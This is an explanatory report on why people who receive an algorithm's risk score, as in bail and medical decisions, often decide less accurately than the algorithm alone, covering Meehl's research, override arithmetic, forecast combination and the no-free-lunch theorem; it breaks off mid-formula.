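# Why people given an algorithm's score often decide worse than the algorithm alone

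## The three ways to decide: person, score, and person with score

Courts, child protection agencies and hospitals often give their staff a computed prediction about a case, such as the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or that a patient has a disease. The staff then make the decision. Social scientists have compared human judgement with formulas since the 1920s, and since the 1960s they have also studied people who see a formula's output before making the final decision. In many of these studies, people decided better with the prediction than without it, but worse than if they had followed it every time. Some studies found the opposite.

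An invented bail case shows what the studies compare. Police have arrested a man for shoplifting, and a judge must either release him until his trial or hold him in jail. (Real courts can also demand money or set conditions, but this example omits those options.) The only worry is that he won't come back. A score is a prediction that a fixed rule or statistical model computes from recorded data. Here the data are his age, the charge and two missed court dates, and his score is a 40% chance of missing the next one. The judge can also see that his sister is in the courtroom and hear her promise to drive him to the hearing, which the database has no field for.

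The judge can decide alone, using the file and what she hears in court. The court can instead decide by score alone, setting a cutoff, say 30%, and detaining everyone whose score reaches it. With a score of 40%, the man stays in jail, and the sister's promise makes no difference. In this report, "the algorithm alone" means decisions made by applying a cutoff to the score. In the third arrangement, the judge sees the 40%, hears the sister, and makes the final decision. If she releases him, that is an override, a decision that departs from the score's recommendation.

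The sister's promise is private information, a fact that the person can see but the algorithm cannot. Such information is the most obvious reason to let the judge make the final decision. Whether it is a good enough reason depends on how often men with this record and a helpful sister appear in court, and the judge may have only a rough idea of how often that happens.

The right cutoff for detaining a defendant depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let *p* be the chance that he misses court, *a* the harm of jailing someone who would have come back, and *b* the harm of a missed court date. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*a* if he is detained and *pb* if he is released, so detention does less harm when *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*). The cutoff should be 50% if the court considers the two errors equally bad, and 30% if it considers a missed date a little more than twice as bad as a needless detention.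 *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) sets out the same rule for medicine, where a doctor should switch treatments once the probability of illness reaches a threshold that depends on the patient's welfare. Someone has to choose the threshold, because it can't be derived from data about court attendance.

Giving a person the score can count as a success in two ways. Augmentation means that the person with the score does better than the person alone. Complementarity means that the person with the score does better than both the person alone and the algorithm alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call complementarity "synergy" in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. They describe an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants were right 55% of the time alone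 and 69% with an algorithm's predictions, but the algorithm alone was right 73% of the time, so the experiment showed augmentation without complementarity. When the same researchers used the same design for classifying pictures of birds, they found complementarity, with people alone reaching 81%, the algorithm 73% and the two together 90%.

Both tasks show augmentation, but only the bird task shows complementarity. A study that reports only augmentation therefore shows that the score helps people decide, but not whether a person should have the last word. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that measuring augmentation makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, because the algorithm can't then be used alone. Even there, readers would need the algorithm's own accuracy to see how much accuracy is lost by requiring a person.

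### From Meehl to Dawes, Faust and Meehl

Grove and Meehl (1996) describe the earliest comparison they know of, a study of parole, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 Illinois offenders. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as the crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of the cases undecided.

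The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 such studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. "Clinical" here means that a person combines the facts mentally, and "statistical" means that a formula does. By Grove and Meehl's count, the formula did as well as the person or better in all of them. Their own later tally covers 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 64 came out about even and 8 favoured the clinician. They counted a study as even if the gap was smaller than roughly the difference between 50% and 60% correct. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts the formula's average advantage at about 10%. Formulas therefore rarely do worse than clinicians, though they often do no better. Even the ties reflect poorly on the clinicians, because in most of the studies they had all the information the formula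 had and more.

When a formula and a person's judgment disagree about a case, somebody has to follow one of them. Grove and Meehl make this point to answer the common reply that good practitioners use both methods, so there is nothing to argue about. In their example, the formula predicts that a dental school applicant will do well and the admissions committee predicts that she will do badly, and the school can't both admit and reject her.

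That makes "use both" a testable question, which the psychologist Jack Sawyer took up in 1966. Meehl had already distinguished the kind of data from the way of combining them. Sawyer's review separated how information is gathered from how it is combined, and it included the case in which a clinician receives the statistical prediction and may improve on it. The separation matters because people can be good at gathering information but poor at combining it. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) gives an example from Hodgkin's disease, which was incurable at the time of the study. Pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and also gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long patients lived, but a formula that used the same pathologists' nine ratings predicted survival modestly well, so the pathologists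 had found useful information in the slides but lost it when they combined it.

Dawes and colleagues report that clinicians who received a statistical model's prediction did worse than the model alone in the few settings studied. In one experiment, by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people tried to pick the winner of baseball's Most Valuable Player award from pairs of candidates. The experimenters told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Following that rule every time would have given 14 right answers. On average, neither the people who knew a lot about baseball nor those who knew less reached 14, and the more knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule less. An older study by Goldberg had found the same with experts who diagnosed psychiatric patients from a personality test. Two experiments and a review are limited evidence,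 and Dawes and colleagues themselves regret that researchers had examined so few settings.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl had made the broader case in a 1989 review article, which took the argument well beyond psychology. They wrote that giving a clinician facts the formula lacks often does nothing to close the gap between them. But their 1993 chapter mentions an intensive care doctor who had examined the patients in person and whose predictions beat a scoring system called APACHE-II. Such a win is much harder to interpret than a win by a formula with less information, because the doctor may have reasoned better or may just have known more. A later version of the system, APACHE-III, went on to beat doctors' judgement at predicting survival.

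### Counting errors in 100 cases

Later studies use several measures of success, which can give different results. In an invented example, a court releases all 100 defendants who come before it as an experiment, and 20 of them miss their court date. Before the release, the judge writes down whom she would detain, first without the score and then with it, and a clerk applies the 30% cutoff to the scores.

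| | Would detain, misses court | Would detain, appears (false positive) | Would release, misses court (false negative) | Would release, appears | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 8 | 17 | 12 | 63 | 71 |
| Algorithm alone | 14 | 11 | 6 | 69 | 83 |
| Judge with score | 11 | 14 | 9 | 66 | 77 |
| Release everyone | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 |

The last column shows accuracy. The score raises the judge's accuracy from 71 to 77, but she would have been right in six more cases had she always followed it, so this is augmentation without complementarity. The gap comes entirely from her overrides. For instance, she might have released seven people above the cutoff and detained seven below it, and been right in 4 of those 14 cases and wrong in 10. With yes-or-no decisions, the person with the score beats the algorithm alone exactly when more overrides are right than wrong.

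The bottom row shows why accuracy alone can mislead. Releasing everyone takes no skill but gets 80 cases right, more than the judge does with or without help, because most people come back. It is therefore useful to look at the two types of error separately. A false positive here is a person detained who would have appeared, and a false negative is a person released who doesn't appear. The judge alone has a false positive rate of 17 in 80, or 21%, and a false negative rate of 12 in 20, or 60%. For the algorithm alone, the rates are 14% and 30%. Medical papers usually report the complements of these rates. Sensitivity is the share of true cases caught (70% for the algorithm), and specificity is the share of the others correctly left alone (86%).

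Accuracy and the two error rates measure the quality of decisions, while the other two measures assess the score itself, before anyone has chosen a cutoff. Suppose 10 of the defendants had a score of 80%, 15 had 40% and 75 had 8%, and that 8, 6 and 6 of them, respectively, missed court. This score is calibrated, which means that among people with a given predicted probability, the event happens about that often. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a score of 20% for every defendant would also be calibrated in this group but useless for telling them apart.

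The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well a score separates defendants who missed court from those who appeared. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who appeared, with a tie counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for a coin toss, 1 for perfect ranking, and 0.80 for the score in this example. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted probability would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged.

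*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) objects that the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions reveals little about whether clinicians or formulas had the better probabilities. Suppose that two forecasters predict "yes" whenever they think an event more likely than not. If one thinks the chance is 5% and the other 45%, both predict "no" and get the same mark. The objection has some basis, since much of the early literature recorded only yes-or-no predictions. It doesn't make the clinicians' decisions in those studies any better, but it does limit what anyone can infer about their beliefs.

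### Missing outcomes and unequal rates

No real court releases everybody to see what happens. A detained defendant cannot miss court, so nobody learns whether he would have. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels: the outcome is visible for only some of the cases, because the decision itself hides the rest. Child protection has a version of it too, since an agency that declines to investigate a report may never find out whether the child was in danger. The difficulty is worst exactly where judge and score disagree. If the judge jailed a man whom the algorithm alone would have released, the records contain no answer as to who was right. (Economists have found a partial way round this by using differences between lenient and strict judges.)

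In a Pennsylvania parole study that Dawes and colleagues describe, the parole board made final decisions on 743 prisoners and released 84.7% of them, following its interviewer's recommendation in all but one case. About a quarter of those released failed within a year. The interviewers' ratings had practically no relation to who failed (the highest correlation was 0.06), while a model using three facts from the file reached a modest 0.22. These results may understate the interviewers' skill because the follow-up covers only released prisoners. If the interviewers correctly picked out the most dangerous prisoners, those men were still in prison and could not raise the correlation. The board refused only about one prisoner in seven, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it may explain some of it.

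A comparison can also go wrong when one decision-maker is stricter than the other. Suppose a lenient judge detains only 10 of the 100 defendants, 8 of whom would have missed court. Of the 90 she releases, 12 fail to appear, or 13%. Under the 30% cutoff, only 6 of the 75 people released fail to appear, or 8%, so the algorithm seems better. But if the cutoff is raised to 50%, the algorithm alone also detains 10 people, 8 of whom would have missed court, and its record is identical to hers. The earlier gap came entirely from strictness, which any judge could match by detaining more people. To compare skill, one has to hold the rate of release fixed, or in child protection the rate of investigation, and see who chose the better cases. How many people to detain is a separate question about the harms *a* and *b*.

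Grove and Meehl applied a related rule to their 136 studies, excluding comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict but the formula had to predict every case. Otherwise, the clinicians might have outperformed the formula by skipping hard cases, as Burgess's psychiatrists had the chance to do.

All of this concerns predictive accuracy. A decision may also serve other aims, such as giving an offender the sentence he deserves, and an override that lowers accuracy can be right on those grounds. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, adds that Meehl's result holds only when there are few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and the evaluation looks only at averages over many cases. Bail fits these conditions fairly well. The last condition bothers people most, because each defendant is a single case. Grove and Meehl reply with the example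 of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose a revolver with one live round or one with five. The odds should still guide his choice, even though he will fire only once.

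## Why adding a person's judgement can lower accuracy

A judge who sees an algorithm's score seems able to decide at least as accurately as the algorithm alone. She also has information the algorithm lacks, and if that information is worthless, she can ignore it and apply the algorithm's cutoff.

A theorem in decision theory makes this intuition precise for an ideal Bayesian reasoner, meaning someone who holds consistent probabilities, revises them by Bayes's rule when new facts come in, and picks the option with the best expected result. Such a reasoner never expects to do worse by looking at free information before deciding, and expects to do better if there is any chance that the information will change the decision. Frank Ramsey sketched the theorem in the 1920s, L. J. Savage proved a form of it in 1954, and I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967. Skyrms sets out the proof and history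 in *The Value of Knowledge*.

Suppose a court considers it equally bad to release a man who then misses his court date and to detain one who would have attended, and 40% of men with a certain record would miss court if released. A judge who knows only the record releases them all and makes 40 errors per 100 men. If she also learns a fact that divides the men into two equal groups, with rates of 70% and 10%, she detains the first group and releases the second. She then makes 15 errors in the first group and 5 in the second, or 20 in all. If the rates were instead 45% and 35%, she would still release everyone and make 40 errors. Learning such a fact can't increase her errors, because she changes her original decision for a group only when that reduces them.

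The theorem applies both to a judge who receives a score and to a judge who already has the score and then hears the sister's promise. An ideal reasoner with the score would therefore do at least as well as either the person or the algorithm alone. When real people do worse than the algorithm, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must have failed.

Skyrms lists several conditions for extra information to improve decisions. Gathering the information must not change the thing it is about (his counterexample is a comedian who checks that a match is dry by lighting it). The reasoner must also revise her beliefs correctly and then choose the best option. For her to be accurate over many real cases, her probabilities must also match how often things actually happen. A judge would need to know how reliable her impressions are, how reliable the score is, and how much the two depend on the same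 facts, and few people know any of this.

### Overrides that beat chance and still lose

Some of the loss can be worked out without any theory of belief, just by counting overrides. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the algorithm alone is right (in the earlier bail formula the letter stood for a harm). The person corrects a share *c* of the algorithm's errors and spoils a share *f* of its correct decisions. Her overrides then change accuracy by

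*c*(1 − *a*) − *f* · *a*

and she improves on the algorithm only if *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). For an algorithm that is right 80% of the time, that ratio is 4. She must be more than four times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a right one.

Suppose she overrides 20 of 100 decisions, and is right in 7 cases and wrong in 13. She has corrected 7 of the algorithm's 20 errors, so *c* is 0.35, and reversed 13 of its 80 correct decisions, so *f* is about 0.16. Accuracy falls from 80% to 74%.

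This judge has some skill. If she had picked 20 cases to overrule at random, she would have corrected about 4 of the algorithm's errors and ended with about 68 correct decisions. She corrected 7, but she needed to correct 10 to match the algorithm's accuracy. Because the algorithm is right four times as often as it is wrong, even a fairly discerning judge will overrule more of its correct decisions than its errors.

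She may also have trouble noticing that she is losing, because selective labels hide the result of every override that puts someone in jail.

The break-even point of one half holds only if both errors are equally bad. With the 30% cutoff from the bail example, overriding the score to detain people helps on balance if more than 30% of them would have missed court, while overriding it to release people helps only if more than 70% of them appear. To judge its overrides fairly, a court would have to count the two kinds separately.

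### Averaging two estimates that share their errors

People given a score often settle on a figure somewhere between it and their own rough estimate. Forecasters have studied this kind of compromise for decades, with mostly favorable results. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set. Granger recalled in *Combining Forecasts – Twenty Years Later* that the idea came from seeing a simple average of two competing forecasts beat them both.

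How much a combination gains depends on how large the two errors are and how far they go together. Assume that the score and the person are both right on average. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the score's error, *h* that of the person's error, and *r* the correlation between the errors. If the person's estimate gets weight *w* and the score gets the rest, the variance of the combined error, as given by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues in *The forecast combination puzzle*, is

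(1 − *w*)²*s*² + *w*²*h*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rsh*

and the weight that makes it smallest is

*w* = (*s*² − *rsh*) / (*s*² + *h*² − 2*rsh*).

If a score's errors have a standard deviation of 1, a person's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the correlation between them is 0.6, the most accurate weighted average gives the person a weight of 0.10/1.45, or about 0.07. Even at that weight, the error variance falls only from 1 to 0.99. An equal split raises it to 1.26, and any weight on the person above about 14% gives a less accurate result than the score alone.

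The same score and the same person could do much better together if their errors were less alike:

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the person | Error variance at the best weight | Error variance at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 0.95 | 1.41 |

When the person's errors are unrelated to the score's, an equal average of the two estimates is more accurate than the score alone, even though the person is much less accurate. The average becomes slightly worse than the score if the errors have a correlation of 0.3. The negative weight in the last row is correct. Claeskens and colleagues show that the best weight falls outside the range from 0 to 1 once the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which here is two thirds. The person then tends to make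 the score's errors in exaggerated form, so the best combination moves the score slightly away from her estimate, which a court seems unlikely to do.

The lower rows are probably more realistic. Armstrong writes in *Combining Forecasts* that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly so. To get independent forecasts, he advises using different data or different methods. A judge and a score usually start from the same criminal record, though they process it differently.

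*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of this research, notes that when two forecasts are combined with the best weights, the error variance is never greater than that of the better forecast alone. This is the forecasting version of the theorem about free information, and it has the same limitation, because someone has to know the best weights. Claeskens and colleagues tried to explain why forecasters who estimate those weights from past data often do worse than those who take a plain average. If a weight is uncertain and its errors are unrelated to the forecasts, the combined variance rises by the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts.

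The formula also shows roughly how consistent a person would have to be in weighting her own impression. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the difference between the two estimates has a variance of 1.45. A judge who gave her impression the right weight on average, but let that weight vary from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.07, would lose the entire gain from including it. For example, if she alternated between ignoring her impression and giving it a weight of 14%, she would be exactly as accurate as the score alone.

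### Counting the same evidence twice

Averaging only crudely describes how people should combine evidence about a yes-or-no event. Two sources that each suggest a 60% risk might together justify 80% if they rest on different facts, or just 60% if they rest on the same ones. Bayes's rule handles this with odds. A 20% probability means odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more common it is among people who go on to miss court than among people who appear. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

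Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, use this form to classify the mistakes people make with a score. They take over two weights, *b* and *d*, from the work of Grether on how people revise their beliefs:

log-odds with the score = *b* × (log of the score's likelihood ratio) + *d* × (log-odds from the person's own information)

An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses the right likelihood ratio, which is the ratio for the score *given what she already knows*. Someone with *b* smaller than *d* gives the score too little weight relative to her own information, which is called automation neglect. Someone with *b* larger than *d* gives it too much, which is called automation bias. In the third error, signal dependence neglect, the person uses the wrong likelihood ratio because she treats the score as independent of her own impression,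 although both rest partly on the same facts.

If one defendant in five misses the hearing, the odds of missing it are 1 to 4. A judge reads in a man's file that he has missed two earlier court dates, a record four times as common among defendants who miss court as among those who appear. This raises his odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. She then receives a score based only on those two missed dates. The score has a likelihood ratio of 4 on its own, but she has already counted the missed dates, so the right answer is still 50%. If she treats the score as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by 4 again and gets 4 to 1, or 80%.

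If the court had set its cutoff at 60%, the accurate score would have made her decisions worse, because she would have released him without it and would detain him with it. A 60% cutoff fits a court that considers a needless detention one and a half times as bad as a missed date. Releasing 100 such men would lead to 50 missed dates. Detaining them would lead to 50 needless detentions, which the court would consider as bad as 75 missed dates.

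Partial overlap can even move a judge's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the score also takes account of the man's steady job and comes out at 40%. A judge who knew nothing about him should raise her estimate, because 40% is above the court's average of 20%. But this judge already puts the risk at 50% because of the missed dates. She should infer from the lower score that the rest of his record is reassuring, and lower her estimate to 40%. If she treats the score as separate evidence, she considers only that it is above average (its likelihood ratio taken alone is 8/3) and raises her estimate to 73%.

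Giving the score too little weight is a milder fault. Suppose the man's evasive answers in court, which the score has no data on, have raised the judge's odds from 1:4 to 1:1. The score rests on different facts and has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, so the correct odds are again 1:4, or 20%. With *b* at one half, she multiplies by the square root of 1/4 and reaches 1:2, or 33%. If the cutoff is 40%, she now correctly releases him. If it is 30%, she wrongly detains him, but she would have done the same without the score, so the score has not made her decision worse in either case.

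In general, a person who underweights the score moves toward the correct belief but stops short of it, as long as she weighs her own information properly and gets the score's likelihood ratio right. If she crosses the cutoff, the correct belief is also past it, so an ideal reasoner would have changed the decision too. A person with automation bias can overshoot the correct belief, so she may change decisions that an ideal reasoner would not. If the score's likelihood ratio were 1/2, the correct probability would be 33%, but with *b* = 2 she would go down to 20% and release a man whom a court with a 30% cutoff should detain.

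Agarwal and colleagues prove that automation neglect leaves people no worse off than they would be *without* the score. They don't claim that people do at least as well as the algorithm alone, and the example with the evasive answers shows why. At a cutoff of 30%, the algorithm alone would have put the man's risk at 6% and correctly released him, while the judge who halved the score's weight kept him in jail. Automation neglect alone can therefore produce augmentation without complementarity. When people do worse with a score than without one, the explanation must involve overshooting or double counting. In their experiment with radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues found both automation neglect and signal dependence neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports automation neglect, in a later experiment on advice from an algorithm.

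Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) express the same idea as an equation in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. When errors are measured by their squares, the benefit of showing someone a score equals the value of the new information in it minus a penalty for misusing it. In the example with the two missed dates, the new information has no value. The judge's average squared error for men like this one rises from 0.25 when she believes 50% to 0.34 when she believes 80%, so the penalty is 0.09.

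The overlap coefficient is the share of the algorithm's facts that the person already has. In a model of people who double count these shared facts, a score always helps when the overlap is low. With moderate overlap, a weak score makes their decisions worse, but a strong enough one still improves them. The accuracy of the algorithm alone is therefore a poor guide to how useful it will be to an expert, because a more accurate score may just be a better summary of what she has already read.

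### The no-free-lunch theorem

Better calibrated judges wouldn't solve the problem either. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) consider two or more perfectly calibrated forecasters, human or machine, who each give a probability for a yes-or-no event. The aim is to get as many cases right as possible, so both kinds of error count equally and each forecaster acting alone would use a cutoff of 50%. A fixed rule then turns the probabilities into one yes or no, for example by averaging them, taking a majority vote or following the most confident forecaster. The rule uses no other information, such as records of how the forecasters have performed on the same cases.

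They prove that every rule of this kind will, for some set of cases, do worse than the *least* accurate forecaster, unless it always follows the same one. (There is an exception for forecasters who are certain, and a harmless one for probabilities of exactly 50%.)

Twenty-four invented defendants are enough to see how this happens. Six of them will miss court.

| Number of defendants | Outcome | Score | Judge's probability | Average |
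|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | miss court | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| 2 | appear | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 7 | appear | 0% | 30% | 15% |
| 3 | miss court | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| 2 | appear | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| 7 | appear | 30% | 0% | 15% |

The score is calibrated. It is 60% for five people, three of whom miss court, 30% for ten people, three of whom miss court, and 0% for nine people, who all appear. The judge's estimates are calibrated too, with the same numbers at each level. With a cutoff of 50%, the score and the judge each make five errors. Their average makes six, because everyone who misses court gets 60% from one and 30% from the other, which averages to 45%. Following whichever estimate is further from 50% leads to the same six errors.

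Yet the two sets of probabilities together are enough to predict every outcome. Someone who had kept records of both would have noticed that defendants given a 60% and a 30% always miss their court date, and that those given a 60% and a 0% never do. The judge cannot work this out from her own probabilities, however well calibrated they are, and in another court the same pairs could mean the opposite. The theorem does not apply to an ideal Bayesian reasoner because she knows how likely a missed date is for each pair of probabilities.

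If the forecasters are calibrated, one form of collaboration is always safe. A court can follow one forecaster by default and let the other overrule it only when certain. If the judge in the example overrides the score only where her own probability is 0%, the number of errors falls from five to three. Being very confident isn't enough. A calibrated judge is right in 95% of *all* the cases to which she assigns 95%, but she may be right much less often in those where the score disagrees with her, and an override only changes the decision in those cases. A calibrated judge who is certain is never wrong, even when the score disagrees with her. Real people sometimes feel certain and are wrong, and the guarantee does not cover them.

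The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that combining people and scores usually fails. It also applies only when accuracy is measured by counting right and wrong decisions. Peng and colleagues mention that with squared error, averaging the probabilities never does worse than the worst forecaster. The same was true in the airline-style example above, where equal weights gave a variance of 1.26, worse than the score's 1 but much better than the person's 2.25.

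Combining predictions can work in other settings because the errors are independent or because there is evidence about which predictor to trust. Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority vote is more accurate than a single juror who is right more often than not, assumes that jurors err independently. Machine learning methods that merge many predictors often learn from past cases which predictor to trust and when. A court cannot make a judge's errors independent of a score's when both use the same file. It could record both predictions and the outcomes, but some outcomes would be missing because the court's decisions affect which ones can be observed, a problem known as selective labels.

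### What private information can achieve

Complementarity is still possible under these arguments, but it probably requires the person to have information that the score doesn't already reflect and to use it consistently.

Two sources that are each too weak to act on can be strong enough together. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an algorithm each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. Because healthy people far outnumber the sick, a single flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, and few doctors would start a serious treatment at that probability. If the doctor and the algorithm rely on independent evidence and both flag the patient, the probability rises to 83.1%. If they both react to the same shadow on the same X-ray, it stays at 6.5%.

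The same calculation applies to the sister's promise in the bail example. The man's score was 40%, which is odds of 2 to 3, and the cutoff was 30%. Suppose that, whatever the facts in the score, such promises are twice as common among defendants who appear as among those who don't. His odds then fall to 1 to 3, or 25%, and the judge should release him. If the promises are only a tenth more common among those who appear, his risk is still about 38% and she should not. Her decision should change at a ratio of about 1.6. She can't find the true ratio in a single hearing, and if she gives such promises a lot of weight with one defendant and none with the next, she will lose much of their predictive value.

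A person is justified in overriding even a very accurate score when they know a decisive fact that isn't in any database, such as that the defendant will be in hospital on the day of the hearing, but such facts are rare.

The judge whose 20 overrides lowered accuracy from 80 to 74 may still have had private information. Suppose that in 6 of those cases she acted on an important fact that the score didn't include, and was right in 5. In the other 14 she acted on a general impression, formed largely from the same file, and was right in 2. If she had made only the 6 overrides based on important facts, she would have corrected 5 errors and spoiled 1 correct decision, and accuracy would have risen to 84.

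## Laboratory experiments and their pooled results

Because of selective labels, a court often can't learn whether a judge's override was right. A laboratory experiment avoids that problem by using cases with known outcomes. The researcher chooses the score and who sees it, and can then check whether each override was right. But many participants are students or online workers, and their decisions don't affect real defendants.

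### Paying people to do better than a rule

The 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, which included the baseball task, also had people predict which students would win honours. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, describe it in a review of 74 studies of payment. Participants saw the grades of 20 students. They also had a simple formula that was right 70% of the time, and the experimenters told them so and warned that it was hard to beat. Participants who earned nothing for accuracy mostly used the formula and got 66% right. Those who earned ten cents a case used it less and got 63%. (A table in the same review gives 70% and 64%, so the size of the drop is uncertain.)

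Participants could have beaten this formula only by luck. Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2022), in *Education Increases Decision-rule Use*, learned from Arkes that the researchers had simulated the data so that everything outside the formula was random. Each override therefore lowered the chance of being right from 70% to roughly 30%, an average loss of about 0.4 correct answers. By that arithmetic, participants did worse than the formula even though they followed it in most cases, since 66% accuracy corresponds to about two overrides in 20 cases and 63% to three or four.

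Neumann and colleagues cite the Arkes study among those in which telling people the outcome after each case made their judgements less consistent and so less accurate. A formula that is right 70% of the time fails about six times in 20, and someone who sees every failure may start looking for a pattern that isn't there. But telling participants that the formula predicted better than human judgement led them to use it more, and their accuracy rose.

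An experiment by Ashton (1990), also in Camerer and Hogarth's review, suggests why payment can make decisions worse. People rated company bonds from three financial figures, and some competed for a cash prize. The prize raised the average number of correct ratings from 4.64 to 5.58 among people without a decision aid, but lowered it from 6.38 to 6.04 among those given an aid that combined the figures into a score. Camerer and Hogarth's explanation is that payment makes people try harder, and when a good formula is available, they put the extra effort into adding their own judgement to it. However, people with both the aid and the prize did better than those with only the prize, so the aid still produced augmentation.

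The effect of payment may not be general. In an experiment by Neumann and colleagues that used real data on human performance, and in which information outside the rule could in principle be useful, payment slightly increased use of the rule. They also showed some participants a short video explaining why rules predict better than intuition. These participants departed from the rule less and predicted more accurately right after the video, but the gain in accuracy had disappeared a month later.

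### Aversion and appreciation

People may also give up on an algorithm because they have seen it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the model perform were less willing to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. The researchers named this reluctance algorithm aversion. They also found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after both make the same mistake.

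Almost anyone who watches a score for long will see it make mistakes. A score that is right 80% of the time makes about six errors in 30 cases. Those errors are a reason to drop the score only if the alternative makes fewer.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) seemed to find the opposite. Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

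The Logg and Dietvorst experiments asked people to compare different things. Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, and they were weighing it against advice from strangers. In the Dietvorst experiments, people had seen the algorithm's errors, and the human alternative was often their own judgement. When Logg and colleagues had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. It also weakened among professional forecasters, who took less of the algorithm's advice than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

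Dietvorst (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, cites work in which people gave more weight to experts' forecasts than to algorithms'. Logg and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's, and in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's advice on an operation more often than a computer's. People seem to rate an algorithm above an anonymous stranger but often below an expert, a friend or themselves.

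A person can appreciate an algorithm in this sense and still show automation neglect. If she moves halfway towards an algorithm's estimate but only a third of the way towards a stranger's, she appreciates the algorithm. But in the earlier forecasting example with a correlation of 0.6, her halfway answer would be less accurate than the score alone.

A bail judge probably resembles Dietvorst's participants more than Logg's, because she compares the score with her own opinion and has seen it fail. She also sees a biased sample of its failures because of selective labels. She may hear about a released defendant who disappears but not about one jailed needlessly.

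### Predicting missed court dates and unpaid loans

Ben Green and Yiling Chen brought the comparison closer to real decisions in two 2019 papers, *Disparate Interactions* and *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the pretrial task, participants read short profiles of real defendants, with facts such as age, charge and criminal record, and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again before trial. They earned more for accurate estimates. The second paper's lending task had the same form, but participants estimated how likely a borrower was to fail to repay. Some participants saw only the profile, and others also saw a statistical model's estimate.

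In *Disparate Interactions*, which covered only the pretrial task, participants who saw the model's estimates still predicted less accurately than the model. In the second paper, Green and Chen tried several ways of presenting the model, such as asking some participants for their own estimate first, giving others an explanation of the model, and telling others the outcome after each case. People consistently predicted better with the model than without it. But under every arrangement they were poor at judging the accuracy of their own predictions and the model's, and they didn't rely on the model more where it performed better.

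The participants therefore lacked the knowledge of their own and the score's reliability that sensible overrides require.

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen also found that race affected how participants used the score. Having the score led to higher risk estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants, a difference that an average accuracy figure wouldn't show.

The participants read much the same facts that the model used, so they had little information of their own to add. A judge who sees the defendant in person has more information, but an experiment with written profiles can't show whether she would use it well.

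### Pooling 106 experiments

The hotel and bird examples come from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which shows how common such results are. They found 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept the 74 that met their criteria, which included reporting the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

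The experiments measured success in different units, such as accuracy or error. To combine them, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

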